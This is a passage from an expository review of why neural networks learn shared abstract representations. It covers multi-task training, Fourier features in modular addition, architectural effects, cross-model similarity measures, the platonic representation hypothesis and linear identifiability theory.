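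With a single task, the representation in the last hidden layer collapsed onto one dimension, which separated yes from no. With two tasks, it was flat and two-dimensional. When there were at least as many tasks as latent variables, the network represented all five variables abstractly. Johnston and Fusi report that abstract representations also formed with reinforcement learning, and when only some of the tasks were closely related to the latent variables.

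This is the clearest experimental support for the task-demand explanation, because the variables appear without any change to the data or the architecture. Its main weakness is that the correct answers to the tasks give a great deal of information about the variables. Suppose the latent variables are independent and normally distributed, and five questions each divide the space of their values in half, with boundaries at right angles to one another. A linear formula could then recover 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance in every latent variable from the five correct answers alone. Scene names give much less information about where an airplane is in a photograph. The experiment shows that many tasks can make a network organize its representation around shared variables, but in this case the answers already came close to labeling those variables.

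The 2024 follow-up *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* found the same effect in recurrent networks, which feed their previous state back in at every step. Networks trained on several tasks formed shared representations of two latent variables, arranged as a flat sheet of stable states. The paper suggests that training on each task keeps the representation from being reduced to only what is needed for the others. Theoretical work has since begun on when and how this happens, including *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), which looks for exact solutions to the dynamics of abstraction.

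### Addition on a circle

Useful shared variables don't have to be everyday concepts. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed value, the modulus, like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 5, 3 + 4 equals 2. A network receives the two numbers as arbitrary symbols and has to output their sum.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned to add numbers modulo 113. The transformer represented each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies (Fourier components) and used them to turn addition into rotation around a circle.

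For a modulus of 5, place the number a at an angle of 72° × a, so that five steps make a full turn. The network can then represent 3 and 4 as:

- 3: cosine −0.809, sine −0.588 (216°)
- 4: cosine 0.309, sine −0.951 (288°)

The cosine of the combined angle is the product of the cosines minus the product of the sines:

(−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.250 − 0.559 = −0.809.

The sine is

(−0.588 × 0.309) + (−0.809 × −0.951) = −0.182 + 0.769 = 0.588, up to rounding.

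These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the position of the number 2. The network can score each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c's position and this one. It can do the same at a second frequency, with steps of 144° instead of 72°.

| Answer c | Score with steps of 72° | Score with steps of 144° | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
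| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer here, but the second increases its lead over the wrong answers. With a modulus of 113, steps of about 3.2° would give the two nearest wrong answers a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, so a network benefits greatly from combining several frequencies.

The circle exists only in the relation between the inputs and the correct answers, so the result supports task demand more than a data-structure explanation based on the inputs alone. The network reuses the same cosines and sines for every sum. A mathematician can name these variables, but few people would think of "the cosine of 14 turns divided by 113, times the number" as a concept. Researchers who searched this network only for familiar properties, such as whether a number is even, could miss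 the variables it uses to add.

### Signal strength in synthetic images

Researchers can also keep the task the same and change how visible a concept is. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Core Francisco Park and colleagues did this with image generators trained on simple synthetic pictures of objects that varied in properties such as color and size. They define a concept's signal as how strongly the picture changes when the concept changes. For example, making the two colors in the training pictures more different strengthens the signal for color.

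The generators learned concepts with stronger signals sooner, so changing the pictures could change the order in which concepts were learned. This agrees with the theory of Saxe and colleagues, in which a linear network learns the strongest correlations first. A network can therefore learn a more complex concept before a simple or low-level one if the complex concept changes the pictures more.

These concepts were labeled, because each generator received their values as part of its input. The experiment therefore concerns how quickly a network learns to use a concept whose values it is given. For an airplane detector in a scene classifier, the relevant signal would also depend on how much the airplane helps predict the scene.

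### A bottleneck in a recurrent network

Some researchers think that networks form compact variables when they have to compress their input. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this with time series that have known latent variables. They simulated systems with three variables, such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. They used a random mapping to turn the three variables into ten, added noise, and trained a network to predict the next ten values. They used three systems for training and three others for testing.

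The core of the network was a reservoir, a recurrent layer of 500 units with fixed weights. A trainable linear layer, the bottleneck, reduced the reservoir's activity to fewer values, and a linear readout used these to make the prediction. With the bottleneck, the network could predict both new random mappings of the training systems and systems that were not in the training data. Without it, the network fitted the training data but failed on both tests.

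The bottleneck's activity varied mainly in three directions, which closely matched the true latent variables. The network had no labels for these variables, so the result supports the idea that a good predictor of structured data tends to recover the data's latent variables. The matching directions were combinations of units, so single units may not have matched the variables.

Whether compression caused the improvement is less clear. The bottleneck worked best when it was ten values wide, as wide as the output. At that width, the readout can still compute any linear formula that turns 500 values into ten. Removing the bottleneck also removed the only part of the network trained by gradient descent. The improvement may therefore come from training a representation at all, which would favor the training-bias explanation over compression.

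Rajpal and Goodman also measured whether the learned variables predict their own future better than the separate units do. If V is the learned representation, reduced to three dimensions, and Y¹, …, Y⁵⁰⁰ are the reservoir units, their measure of "causal emergence" is

Ψ = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ I(Yⁱ_t; V_t+1),

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. During training, Ψ first fell and then rose, although the prediction error fell throughout. Networks whose representations predicted their own future well also made smaller errors.

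The sum counts the same information once for every unit that carries it. If 500 units each carried the same 0.01 bits about the future, the sum would be 5 bits. Ψ is therefore useful for comparing networks of the same size, but its value for a single network means little. Rajpal and Goodman write that it is unclear whether a network needs an emergent representation to generalize, and they leave this question to future experiments.

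### Convolution and pooling

In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner offers an explanation based on architecture. He starts from a puzzle in John Locke's account of general ideas. The general idea of a triangle has to cover both equilateral and non-equilateral triangles, although no single triangle can be both. Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks solve this problem by gradually removing "nuisance variation", meaning differences, such as those in position, size and angle, that don't affect what something is.

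In his account, convolution detects features and pooling discards small differences in their position. A max-pooling unit takes a convolutional filter's responses at several neighboring positions and passes on only the largest. If a filter for vertical edges gives 0, 7, 0 and 0 at four positions, the pooling unit outputs 7. If the edge moves one position to the right, the responses become 0, 0, 7 and 0, and the output is still 7. The next layer can combine such outputs into corners and shapes without learning every possible arrangement of edges.

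Buckner calls the repeated process transformational abstraction. He considers one format more abstract than another for a set of classification tasks if it tolerates more of the variation that makes those tasks difficult. This fits the finding that scene classifiers have more object detectors in their later layers. His account also involves task demand, because he expects the transformations that help a network recognize chairs to help it recognize tables and beds too.

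But pooling can't be the whole explanation, even in convolutional networks. Buckner reports that Hong and colleagues found information about nuisance variables, such as an object's position and size, to be most accessible in the deepest layers, so these networks don't simply discard it. He also mentions a dispute about whether max-pooling is necessary, and claims only that networks relevant to biology need some way of combining responses across positions.

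Networks without convolution provide a stronger test of whether abstraction requires Buckner's two operations, convolution and max-pooling. The language models that represent Texas or a spider as an intermediate step have neither, so a network can form abstract variables without them. CLIP's image network also yielded localized concepts, though only after researchers pooled its patch tokens. But ViT-B/16, which also lacks both operations, mostly did not show the localized part detectors seen in convolutional networks.

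Convolution may thus affect where and how easily a concept forms more than whether it can form. Tomasini and Wyart's experiments support this, since shared filters greatly reduced the number of examples needed. Transformers are an imperfect control because they also apply the same weights at every position, and attention can combine information across positions, much as pooling does. The comparison rules out convolution and max-pooling as requirements, but not these more general properties. The models also differ in training data and tasks.

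### Depth, width and nonlinearity

Zhou and colleagues dissected several architectures and found the largest number of distinct concepts in the last convolutional layer of ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They conclude that depth encourages more complex concepts. But the last convolutional layer of their ResNet has 2,048 units and AlexNet's has 256, so ResNet has eight times as many chances to match a concept. VGG had the most concepts per unit. The deeper networks also classify scenes more accurately, so it is difficult to separate the effect of depth from the effect of accuracy.

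Zhou and colleagues' experiment on width is better controlled. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the last convolutional layer to 768 units. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard network's, but the number of distinct concepts rose considerably. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more concepts. They suggest that either the architecture can't separate any more concepts, or no more of them are useful for recognizing scenes. Only the second would support task demand. Keeping the wide layer and adding new tasks would test this.

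A small change to the layers can also change what single units detect, with little effect on accuracy. Batch normalization rescales each unit's activity using its average and spread over a batch of images. Adding it to AlexNet raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of concepts that matched single units. Three copies of the original network with different starting weights had similar numbers of matched concepts, so the drop was not just chance. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and accuracy was 49.2%.

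Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate the axes of a layer. This is only an intuition, since batch normalization rescales each unit separately and doesn't mix them. In another experiment, they retrained the top of an AlexNet and reached 51.9% accuracy on the original representation and 51.7% on a randomly rotated one, which shows that later layers can work about as well after such a rotation. The architecture explanation therefore accounts well for whether concepts align with single units, but dissection can't show whether the concepts also disappeared from combinations of units.

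The choice of nonlinearity can change the whole representation. In 2024, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi compared networks with one hidden layer in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*. With tanh, a smooth function that levels off at both ends, the hidden layer mostly reflected the structure of the correct outputs. With ReLU, which levels off only on the negative side, it kept more of the structure of the inputs, because units specialized in different regions of the input space. An experiment that varies only the task therefore measures the task's effect on the representation for one architecture, and that effect can be stronger or weaker in another.

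## Comparing separately trained networks

Researchers can also train several networks separately and see which features form every time. If the same features appear whatever the random starting weights, they are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. Researchers can test whether the features also depend on architecture or type of data by comparing networks with different architectures, or networks trained on images with networks trained on text. The results depend heavily on how researchers measure agreement between networks.

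### Measures of agreement

Four kinds of measure are common:

- **Unit matching** pairs each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
- **Kernel alignment** compares two tables of similarities. If K_ij is the inner product of the representations of inputs i and j in one network, and L_ij is the same for the other, centered kernel alignment (CKA) is Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²), after subtracting each unit's average activation.
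- **Nearest-neighbor overlap** finds the k inputs with the most similar representations to a given input in each network. The score is the share of these neighbors that the two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs.
- **Stitching** connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a newly trained linear layer. If the combined network performs well, the two representations are compatible.

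These measures can disagree even in very simple cases. Suppose three networks each represent a photograph by the activation of a single unit. The four photographs of each kind are in the same order in every column:

| Photographs | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four airplanes | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0, 3, 1, 4 |
| Four dogs | 100, 101, 103, 104 | 200, 201, 203, 204 | 100, 103, 101, 104 |
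| Four trucks | 200, 201, 203, 204 | 100, 101, 103, 104 | 200, 203, 201, 204 |

With one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two networks' activations. It is 0.25 for A and B, because the dogs and trucks have changed places, and above 0.99 for A and C. Nearest-neighbor overlap with k = 1 gives the opposite ranking. It is 1 for A and B, because every photograph has the same nearest neighbor in both networks, and 0 for A and C, because no photograph does. With k = 3, the overlap is 1 for both pairs, because every photograph's three nearest neighbors are the other three of its kind.

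Rotating a layer's activations changes neither CKA nor nearest-neighbor overlap. A high score on either can't show that both networks have an airplane unit, or even that both have a direction for airplanes.

### Different starting weights

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four versions of AlexNet on ImageNet with different random starting weights. The networks were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%). The researchers then looked for the best match in the second network for each unit in the first. The share of units with no match above a correlation of 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

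So the networks were most alike in how they represented colors and edges, and least alike in the layers where most object detectors form. One reason may be that networks divide the same information among different numbers of units. For example, one network might use six units for faces and another five, which leaves one of the six without a match. To allow for this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that favored using few of them. About five units were enough for a reasonably accurate prediction in the first layer, and two or three were enough in the second.

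They conclude that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but different axes for them. The evidence comes mainly from the first two layers, because predictions for the later layers were poor even without the penalty. They did not fully understand why. The test is also strict, since it compares activations position by position. If one network's airplane unit responded to noses and another's to tails, the two would correlate weakly although both detect airplanes. Zhou and colleagues found similar concept counts in three copies of AlexNet, which suggests that networks can resemble each other without matching unit by unit.

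### Different vision models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews several comparisons across data sets and architectures. Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained on ImageNet's objects to one trained on scenes, and the combination still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta Neurons", individual units that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. This is the most direct evidence that single-unit features recur, although a search for matching units reveals little about how many units have no match.

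Huh and colleagues compared the representations of 78 vision models by nearest-neighbor overlap. Models that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while those of weaker models differed more. This suggests that competence, not just shared architecture, makes representations more similar.

Sparse autoencoders make it possible to compare individual features that no single unit represents. In 2025, Thasarathan and colleagues trained one shared dictionary of latents to reconstruct the activations of several vision models. They found shared features that ranged from colors and textures to parts and objects. But the training objective favors latents that work for every model, so the method itself produces some of the sharing. Matching separately trained dictionaries avoids this bias but can understate how much the networks share. Even two dictionaries for the same network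 can differ widely, so a poor match between two networks' dictionaries doesn't show that the networks differ.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this model the platonic representation, after Plato's idea that we perceive shadows of an underlying reality. In this analogy, images and captions are shadows of the same events.

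To test this, Huh and colleagues used pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. They checked whether images that a vision model represented similarly had captions that a language model represented similarly. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models. The highest overlap was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks prefer simple solutions. The first is a form of the task-demand explanation and the last is a form of the training-bias explanation, so convergence alone would not favor the data-structure explanation over either of them.

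Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world. Certain networks learn to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from unrelated ones. At the optimum, the inner product of two representations equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a and b occur together) / (P(a) P(b))].

If a runway and an airplane occur together five times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. Suppose each event has exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either. The images then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so a network trained on the images and one trained on the captions learn the same table of similarities. Real captions break this assumption because they omit most of what a photograph shows. The argument also determines only the similarities, not which directions or units represent the runway.

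### Three reanalyses

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures give large models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. With a fixed number of inputs, the CKA of two unrelated representations rises with the number of units. The Wikipedia test used 1,024 pairs, and some models had eight times that many dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Nearest-neighbor overlap is much less affected by width. Its expected value for unrelated representations is k/(n − 1) for k neighbors and n inputs, or about 0.01 when k = 10 and n = 1,024.

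To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, recomputed the best score over all layers, and repeated this many times. The 95th percentile of these scores, τ, became the new zero point:

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if this is negative.

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 would become 0.14. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the overall geometry, and they call this a refinement of the platonic hypothesis.

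*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing nearest-neighbor overlap with CKA changes two things at once, because nearest-neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It links each model's inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects them all, and measures the share of links that two models have in common. This share also rose with model size, and it ranked the 204 pairs of models in almost the same order as nearest-neighbor overlap did, with a correlation of 0.968.

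When You and colleagues also required the distances to agree, the scores fell sharply for both measures. At one setting, a shared link whose length differed by 10% between the models counted as 0.39 instead of 1. The local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. At stricter settings, the growth in scores with model size faded. This is good evidence that exact distances do not converge. The evidence for global convergence is weaker, because the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. At least half of its links are therefore local, which may explain much of the correlation.

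In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question whether the neighborhoods being compared are really local. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, so two models can agree just because both place a car near the few other vehicles. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbor might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the overlap between an image model's ten nearest neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection does not make agreement impossible.

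The overlap between images and text stayed stable when the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the collection. The models therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently, like networks A and C in the example. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. The newer ones no longer followed the earlier upward trend on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, although the trend partly continued on two older benchmarks. They kept the vision models fixed in this test, which could limit how much agreement is possible.

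Two networks may share mid-level concepts even if their representations agree only coarsely. For example, both can distinguish airplanes from other objects without agreeing on which two airplanes look most alike. The reanalyses are therefore stronger evidence against a single shared representation than against shared concepts. But the coarse agreement may come from the output classes or from the nouns in the captions, and these measures can't show whether either network represents wings or wheels.

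### The linear identifiability theorem

Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters. Neural networks are not identifiable, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, ask instead whether the data determine the representation.

Their theorem covers networks that assign probabilities to labels with the formula

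p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where f(x) is the last hidden layer's representation of the input, with M dimensions, g(y) is the list of outgoing weights for label y, and the sum runs over all possible labels y′. Most classifiers have this form, and so do language models, whose labels are the possible next tokens. If two such networks assign the same probabilities to all labels for all inputs, and a diversity condition holds, their last hidden layers are the same up to an invertible linear transformation.

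The proof is short. Let f and g belong to one network and f* and g* to the other. Take two labels a and b, and divide the probability of a by the probability of b. The sums in the denominators cancel, and since both networks give the same ratio, taking logarithms leaves

(g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = (g*(a) − g*(b)) · f*(x).

We can choose M pairs of labels and write the differences as the rows of two matrices, D for the first network and D* for the second. The M equations become D f(x) = D* f*(x). If both matrices are invertible, then f*(x) = (D*)⁻¹D f(x), where the matrix (D*)⁻¹D is the same for every input x.

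The diversity condition requires M such pairs whose differences are independent in both networks, so there must be at least M + 1 labels. A small GPT-2 model has enough, with about 50,000 tokens for 768 dimensions. A standard AlexNet trained on 205 scene categories has too few, because its last hidden layer has 4,096 units and 205 labels give at most 204 independent differences. The layer's output can therefore vary along at least 3,892 dimensions without affecting any probability.

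When the theorem applies and a linear probe can read "airplane" from one network's last hidden layer, some linear probe can read exactly the same values from the other's. The theorem does not determine whether a single unit carries the concept, as in the earlier example with wheels and fur.

### Exact optima and real networks

Separately trained networks never assign exactly the same probabilities, and networks whose probabilities differ only slightly can have very different representations. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nielsen and colleagues showing that two language models can be close in Kullback–Leibler divergence without having similar last-layer representations.

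This can happen with rare tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, this adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence. But the proof uses logarithms of probabilities, and these differ by 6.9. Low test loss therefore doesn't guarantee that two models are close to the case the theorem describes. It doesn't guarantee similar behavior either, since Reizinger and colleagues' models differed on rare prompts despite almost equal test loss.

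Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real networks follow the theorem. In small image networks, pairs of representations became more linearly similar with more training, more data and wider layers. In four GPT-2 models of different sizes, the last hidden layers were more similar than the earlier layers. These results agree with the theorem, but they also show its limit, since mid-level concepts often form in the earlier layers, where the similarity was weaker.

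Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to intermediate layers. If two networks compute the same outputs, their representations at an intermediate layer match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

ε = c√(2L + L²) × Δ,

where c and Δ do not depend on the network. The later layers may stretch or shrink distances between nearby representations by a factor of at most 1 + L. If they change distances by at most 1%, the square root is 0.14, and if they change them by up to 10%, it is already 0.46. So the guarantee is strong only when the later layers barely distort distances. A classifier's later layers often do the opposite, because they bring different photographs of the same class together.

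Nelson and colleagues also measured the error between pairs of trained models. They expressed it as a share of the diameter of the representation space, after finding the best transformation from one model to the other:

| Pair of models | Reordering units | Rotating and rescaling | Any linear transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 21.9% | 15.0% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 38.2% | 20.6% | 17.5% |
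| A masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden parts of images | 19.7% | 10.9% | 3.6% |

In each case, reordering the units left a larger error than rotating the whole space, as we would expect if networks share subspaces more than axes. Nelson and colleagues call the linear agreement between language models excellent, but it was much weaker than the agreement between the masked autoencoders.

### Agreement and recovery of latent variables

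Two networks can learn the same representation without recovering the latent variables that generated the data. Nelson and colleagues therefore distinguish statistical identifiability, which means that separate training runs give the same representation, from structural identifiability, which means that the representation matches the true latent variables. The theorem by Roeder and colleagues concerns only statistical identifiability. It makes no assumption about how latent variables generate the inputs, so it can't show that a network recovers them.

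Structural results need such assumptions. In 2025, Reizinger and colleagues proved that ordinary supervised classification can recover latent variables up to a linear transformation. In their model of the data, each class has a center on a sphere of latent variables, examples follow a specific distribution around these centers, and different latent values always produce different inputs. The class centers must also be diverse enough, much like the labels in Roeder and colleagues' theorem. Although the labels name only the classes, their probabilities depend on where an input lies relative to all the centers, so these probabilities reveal the input's position.

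This nearly explains unlabeled concepts, since a linear probe could then read properties that were never labeled. Reizinger and colleagues confirmed the result on simulated data and found that linear probes could read various properties from ImageNet classifiers. But successful probes on ImageNet do not show that photographs satisfy the proof's assumptions. The proof also requires unlimited data and training that reaches the exact optimum.

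Nelson and colleagues prove a structural result for autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. They assume that reconstruction is perfect, that the latent variables are independent and not normally distributed, and that the process generating images from these variables roughly preserves distances. Moving a white square across a black background is an example of such a process, because each small step changes the same number of pixels. After training, they apply independent component analysis, which rotates the representation until its coordinates are as independent as possible.

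This raised a score that measures how well each coordinate isolates one latent variable. The score rose from 0.34 to 0.79 on synthetic pictures of simple shapes, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on photographs of a real robot setup. Independence is also a doubtful assumption for ordinary photographs, where airplanes and runways tend to appear together.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a more general reason why separately trained networks might agree. According to his 2021 natural abstraction hypothesis, only a small amount of information about most physical systems matters far away from them. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a distant observer can predict most of its effects from its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth proposes that such summaries are the concepts people use, and that many kinds of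 learners will find them.

The central claim of this hypothesis is about the world, so it could be true even if today's networks failed to learn the summaries. A classifier that relies on snow to recognize huskies does not refute the claim, because the classifier's task does not require it to predict much else about dogs.

Wentworth and David Lorell later made part of the idea precise with natural latents. Suppose an observation has two parts, such as the first and second thousand flips of a biased coin. A variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

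- **Mediation.** Once we know the variable, the two parts are independent.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to determine the variable.

The coin's bias approximately satisfies both. If two learners make the same predictions about the observations, and one learner's variable U satisfies redundancy while the other's variable V satisfies mediation, then V determines U. This is because once V is fixed, the two parts are independent, but each still determines U. The values of U computed from the two parts are then independent but always equal, so U must be constant. If both variables satisfy both conditions, each determines the other, and the learners have the same concept up to a change of labels.

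The result also holds approximately. If either part alone leaves at most 0.01 bits of uncertainty about U, and the two parts share at most 0.01 bits of information once V is known, then knowing V leaves at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about U. Unlike the theorem by Roeder and colleagues, this result does not depend on the form of the network.

However, it does not show that natural latents are common or that training finds them. Two loosely correlated measurements may have no natural latent, because neither reveals exactly what they share. The concept "airplane" may also contain too little information to be a natural latent. The front and back halves of an airplane in a photograph share its paint, angle and lighting as well as its type, so a variable that made the halves independent would have to include all of these.

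Measurements would count against the hypothesis if they showed that the distant effects of many ordinary systems depend on too much detail for a short summary. Capable learners would also count against it if they predicted the same part of the world equally well with variables that did not translate into each other or into human concepts. Disagreement between an image model and a caption model is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because the two have different information.

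### Inferring a cause from agreement

If a feature depended on the random starting weights, separate training runs would rarely produce it. Recurrence across runs, data sets and architectures is therefore evidence that a feature comes from structure in the data rather than an accident of training. But the networks in these comparisons all learned by gradient descent, so a general bias of gradient descent could also explain the shared features. The two skull networks show how much a different search method can change the hidden units.

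Shared data can also produce agreement. Many large models learn from overlapping collections of photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often aim for systems that resemble human thinking and favor designs that run well on available hardware. Shuffling the captions, as Gröger and colleagues did, rules out agreement by chance, but not agreement caused by shared data, goals or hardware.

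Training more networks in the same way would not help separate these causes. A hundred networks trained on photographs of huskies in snow might all rely on the snow. Their agreement would correctly reflect the structure of the photographs, but we would learn little about dogs from it.
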